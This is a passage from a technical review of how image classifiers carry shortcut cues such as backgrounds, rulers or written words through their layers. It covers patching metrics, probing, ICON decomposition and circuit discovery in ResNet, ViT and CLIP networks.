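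L = Σ_{u in cue} ‖h_u⁺ − h_u⁻‖ / Σ_{all u} ‖h_u⁺ − h_u⁻‖

The second is withdrawability. At one layer, the experimenters replace the values at the cue's position with those from the version without the cue, and let the later layers run. If z is the original logit of the predicted class, z_patched the logit after this replacement and z_removed the logit for the picture without the cue, then

W = (z − z_patched) / (z − z_removed)

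Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 10 with the water and 6 without it. If patching an early layer lowers the logit to 6.5, W is 3.5/4, or about 0.88, and the patch has removed most of the water's effect. If patching a later layer only lowers the logit to 9.6, W is 0.1.

In 80–89% of the image–cue pairs, locality declined first. The cue's traces had begun to spread through the network, but replacing the values at its original position still removed most of its effect. Later, withdrawability fell as well, and stayed low over several layers in most pairs. The researchers call this "evidence lock-in":

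| Dataset | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median onset, as share of depth | Middle half of onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% | 54–69% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% | 50–65% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 57–75% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% | 54–71% |

Lock-in means that changing the values at the cue's original position no longer removes the cue's effect, which by then must travel through other positions or the class token. The effect may still be reversible. The percentages apply only to cues whose removal lowered the logit by at least a set amount.

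In a ViT that classifies from the class token, patch tokens can no longer influence the class token after the last attention step, so W must be zero there and some loss of withdrawability is inevitable. The informative finding is how early the loss comes, often little more than halfway through the network.

The ResNet-50 result is more surprising. The network's logit is an average over positions, so at the last convolutional layer, W is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from positions over the cue. A low W on Waterbirds means that most of the background's effect reaches the logit through the positions over the bird. The network's receptive fields are wide enough for this, but the background usually fills most of the picture, and Karjauv found that covering the object changed ResNet-50's background cells much less than Swin's. A replication on other networks would be useful.

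The researchers used the measurements to build a correction called Evidence Reset. For each image, a small added network chooses a layer before lock-in, and another reconstructs what the values at the cue's position would have been without the cue. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of object and cue that the classifier handles worst. Averaged over the two networks, it rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Always correcting at the best single layer gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so most of the gain came from correcting at a suitable depth, and a smaller part from choosing the layer for each image.

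### Information that a layer holds but the output ignores

A simpler way to follow a cue is to train a linear probe to predict it from a layer's values. But a probe can find information that the network barely uses, as probably happened with patients' sex in the network that Achara and colleagues trained on balanced X-rays. Huang and Chang compared probing with patching in their counting network. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the tokens of individual shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same kind of token changed the answer, although the probe could read little of the count from it.

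The class token also held a readable count by the middle layers, but patching it affected the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into the class token in the middle layers, which would overwrite the patched value. So the network may use a value even if patching it alone has no effect, just as removing one of two sufficient cues may leave the label unchanged.

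The opposite mismatch, a strong effect with little readable information, also occurs in larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a direction in the internal values of Qwen3-VL-8B that strongly affects the model's behaviour. A probe restricted to that direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54.0% accuracy, while probes restricted to random directions averaged 82.5%.

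Probes cause a further problem in medical audits, where many attributes are correlated. If most of the melanoma photographs in an audit contain a ruler, a probe may detect "ruler" from features that the network uses to recognise melanoma. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, therefore consider all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together. ICON divides up the variation in a layer's values:

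share of concept 1 + … + share of concept *q* + share of the diagnosis + unexplained share = 1

When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes that variation to the concept that contributes more. To test ICON, the researchers added the dark circular frame of a microscope lens to different proportions of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and trained a VGG-16 network on each version. As the proportion rose from 0% to 90%, the microscope's share among the listed concepts at the logits rose from about 0% to 43%.

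Early layers contained information about the microscope both in a network that had never seen it in training and in one that had learned it as a shortcut because it appeared in 40% of the melanoma training images. The microscope's share disappeared over the last few layers of the first network but remained large all the way to the logits in the second.

Rane and colleagues then audited the first network with test sets in which the microscope appeared increasingly often with melanoma. ICON correctly gave the microscope a share of less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The share assigned by the linear probe rose to as much as 12%, although the network had not changed. However, ICON measures variation, not the effect of an intervention, so a large share in a middle layer does not prove that the output depends on the concept. This limitation largely disappears at the logits, because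 the variation there is in the output itself.

Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, also compared networks trained with and without a shortcut. They used a program to find recurring visual patterns in the network with the shortcut, then looked for the same patterns in the network without it. The patterns were still distinct in the second network, and became predictive again when the researchers restored the biased data. Weakening the patterns inside the network changed how much its predictions relied on them. A network may therefore learn a shortcut just by starting to rely on patterns it already represents.

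Training can separate the two properties deliberately. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background, so nothing in the labels favoured the bird over the background. From 64 birds shown on both backgrounds, they estimated the direction *v* in which the class token moves when only the background changes. They then penalised the slope of the network's output *s* in that direction:

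total loss = classification loss + λ · (∇s · v)²

The penalty shown here and several variants raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% without a penalty to between 93% and 97.7%. With this penalty, the original direction still distinguished land from water almost perfectly, so the network could represent the background without relying on it much. The most accurate variants instead removed the background information from the layer.

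A network can still encode a cue that a linear probe fails to detect. Fel and colleagues used a standard method to erase linearly readable information about the background from a middle layer. A new linear probe then detected the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe still reached more than 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

### From a route to an account of the computation

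These experiments show where a cue has an effect in each layer, but not how the network uses the cue. To explain this computation, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of specific units and the connections between them that perform a recognisable task.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting unit in the middle of InceptionV1, an early ImageNet network. Its inputs include units that detect wheels and units that detect car windows. The connection weights favour wheels in the lower part of the unit's field of view and windows in the upper part, so its response depends on how the parts are arranged.

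A heatmap could highlight the same wheels and windows for this unit and for a BagNet that ignores how the parts are arranged. If the wheels were above the windows, the unit should respond less strongly, while a model that adds up separate scores for the parts should respond about as much as before. Olah and colleagues similarly propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They set all the weights of another circuit, which detects curves, by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

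The car detector explains one step of the computation but not a complete classification. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over many units, most of which mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Superposition also makes it hard to trace the car information to a logit. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a researcher has 25 possible connections to disentangle.

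Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search vision transformers for whole routes to a label. They treat the attention heads and the small networks between attention steps as nodes, and the signals between them as edges. For each class, they pair 128 photographs with copies in which an image-editing program has replaced the object with plausible background. Their program, Vi-CD, replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the edited copy. If this hardly changes the correct class's lead, the edge keeps the replacement signal. The edges that keep their original signals make up the circuit.

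In a ViT trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges had nearly perfect accuracy on their own class. Each circuit was tested only on images of that class, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject other objects. But Żukowska and colleagues report that merged circuits for two classes could distinguish between those classes without further training.

A second search for the same class, using different photographs, found a somewhat different circuit. The overlap, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Circuits of equal size with this overlap share 75% to 89% of their edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, where several routes can serve the same function. The order of the search and the choice of photographs could also contribute, as they do in searches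 for minimal sets of patches.

These class circuits also leave out background shortcuts by design. The background is the same in the original and the edited copy, so replacing a signal that depends only on the background changes nothing. If a ViT recognised garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph, the search would miss that shortcut unless the researchers also erased the logo from the edited copy.

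Żukowska and colleagues studied misleading text by pairing photographs with and without a written word. For each of 13 words, they extracted a circuit from OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, and then weakened the direction associated with the word at the circuit's edges. With large text, the share of images that the network labelled as the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on images without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect, so the text's influence depends on the route the researchers found.

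The list of edges identifies the components that pass the signal along, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes the word or why the word outweighs the object. Olah and colleagues' account of the car detector also explains what the components detect and how their signals combine. Nobody has yet explained a complete route from a local cue to a label in this way for the networks discussed here.

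### Mixed states and cues chosen in advance

Patching creates internal states that may never occur when a network processes an ordinary image. In a patched Waterbirds run, the bird's tokens may already contain information from the water, while the tokens around them come from a run on land. A later unit that responded whenever neighbouring tokens carried conflicting information about the scene would be inactive on ordinary photographs but active in the patched run, and the experimenter could mistake its effect for the effect of removing the water.

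*Inference Dynamics* reduces this risk by taking replacement values from a matched picture instead of using zeros or noise. CAAP's mixtures are less natural because they combine a few tokens from a photograph with tokens from a blank image. Izadi and colleagues tried five kinds of blank image and found similar faithfulness scores, so the choice of blank image seems to matter little. However, all five versions combine photograph and blank-image tokens in the same abrupt way.

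The experimenter also has to choose the cue in advance. *Inference Dynamics* requires a mask of the cue's position and a version of the picture without the cue, and Evidence Reset requires the mask even when the classifier is in use. Vi-CD depends on which part of the picture the researchers erase. If a mask covers a truck's logo but misses its shadow or reflection, the remaining trace can still influence the label, and the experimenter may conclude that the logo's effect had already spread inside the network.

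ICON reports how much of a layer's variation the listed concepts leave unexplained, which can show that the list may be incomplete. A large unexplained share may come from an unlisted shortcut, from legitimate features of the disease, or from a listed concept that the network represents non-linearly. Gröbner and colleagues' program finds candidate patterns without a list, but it starts from a network already known to have learned a shortcut. A cue such as the fine detail in Kauffmann and colleagues' factory pictures is even harder to isolate, because it has no separate location to mask.
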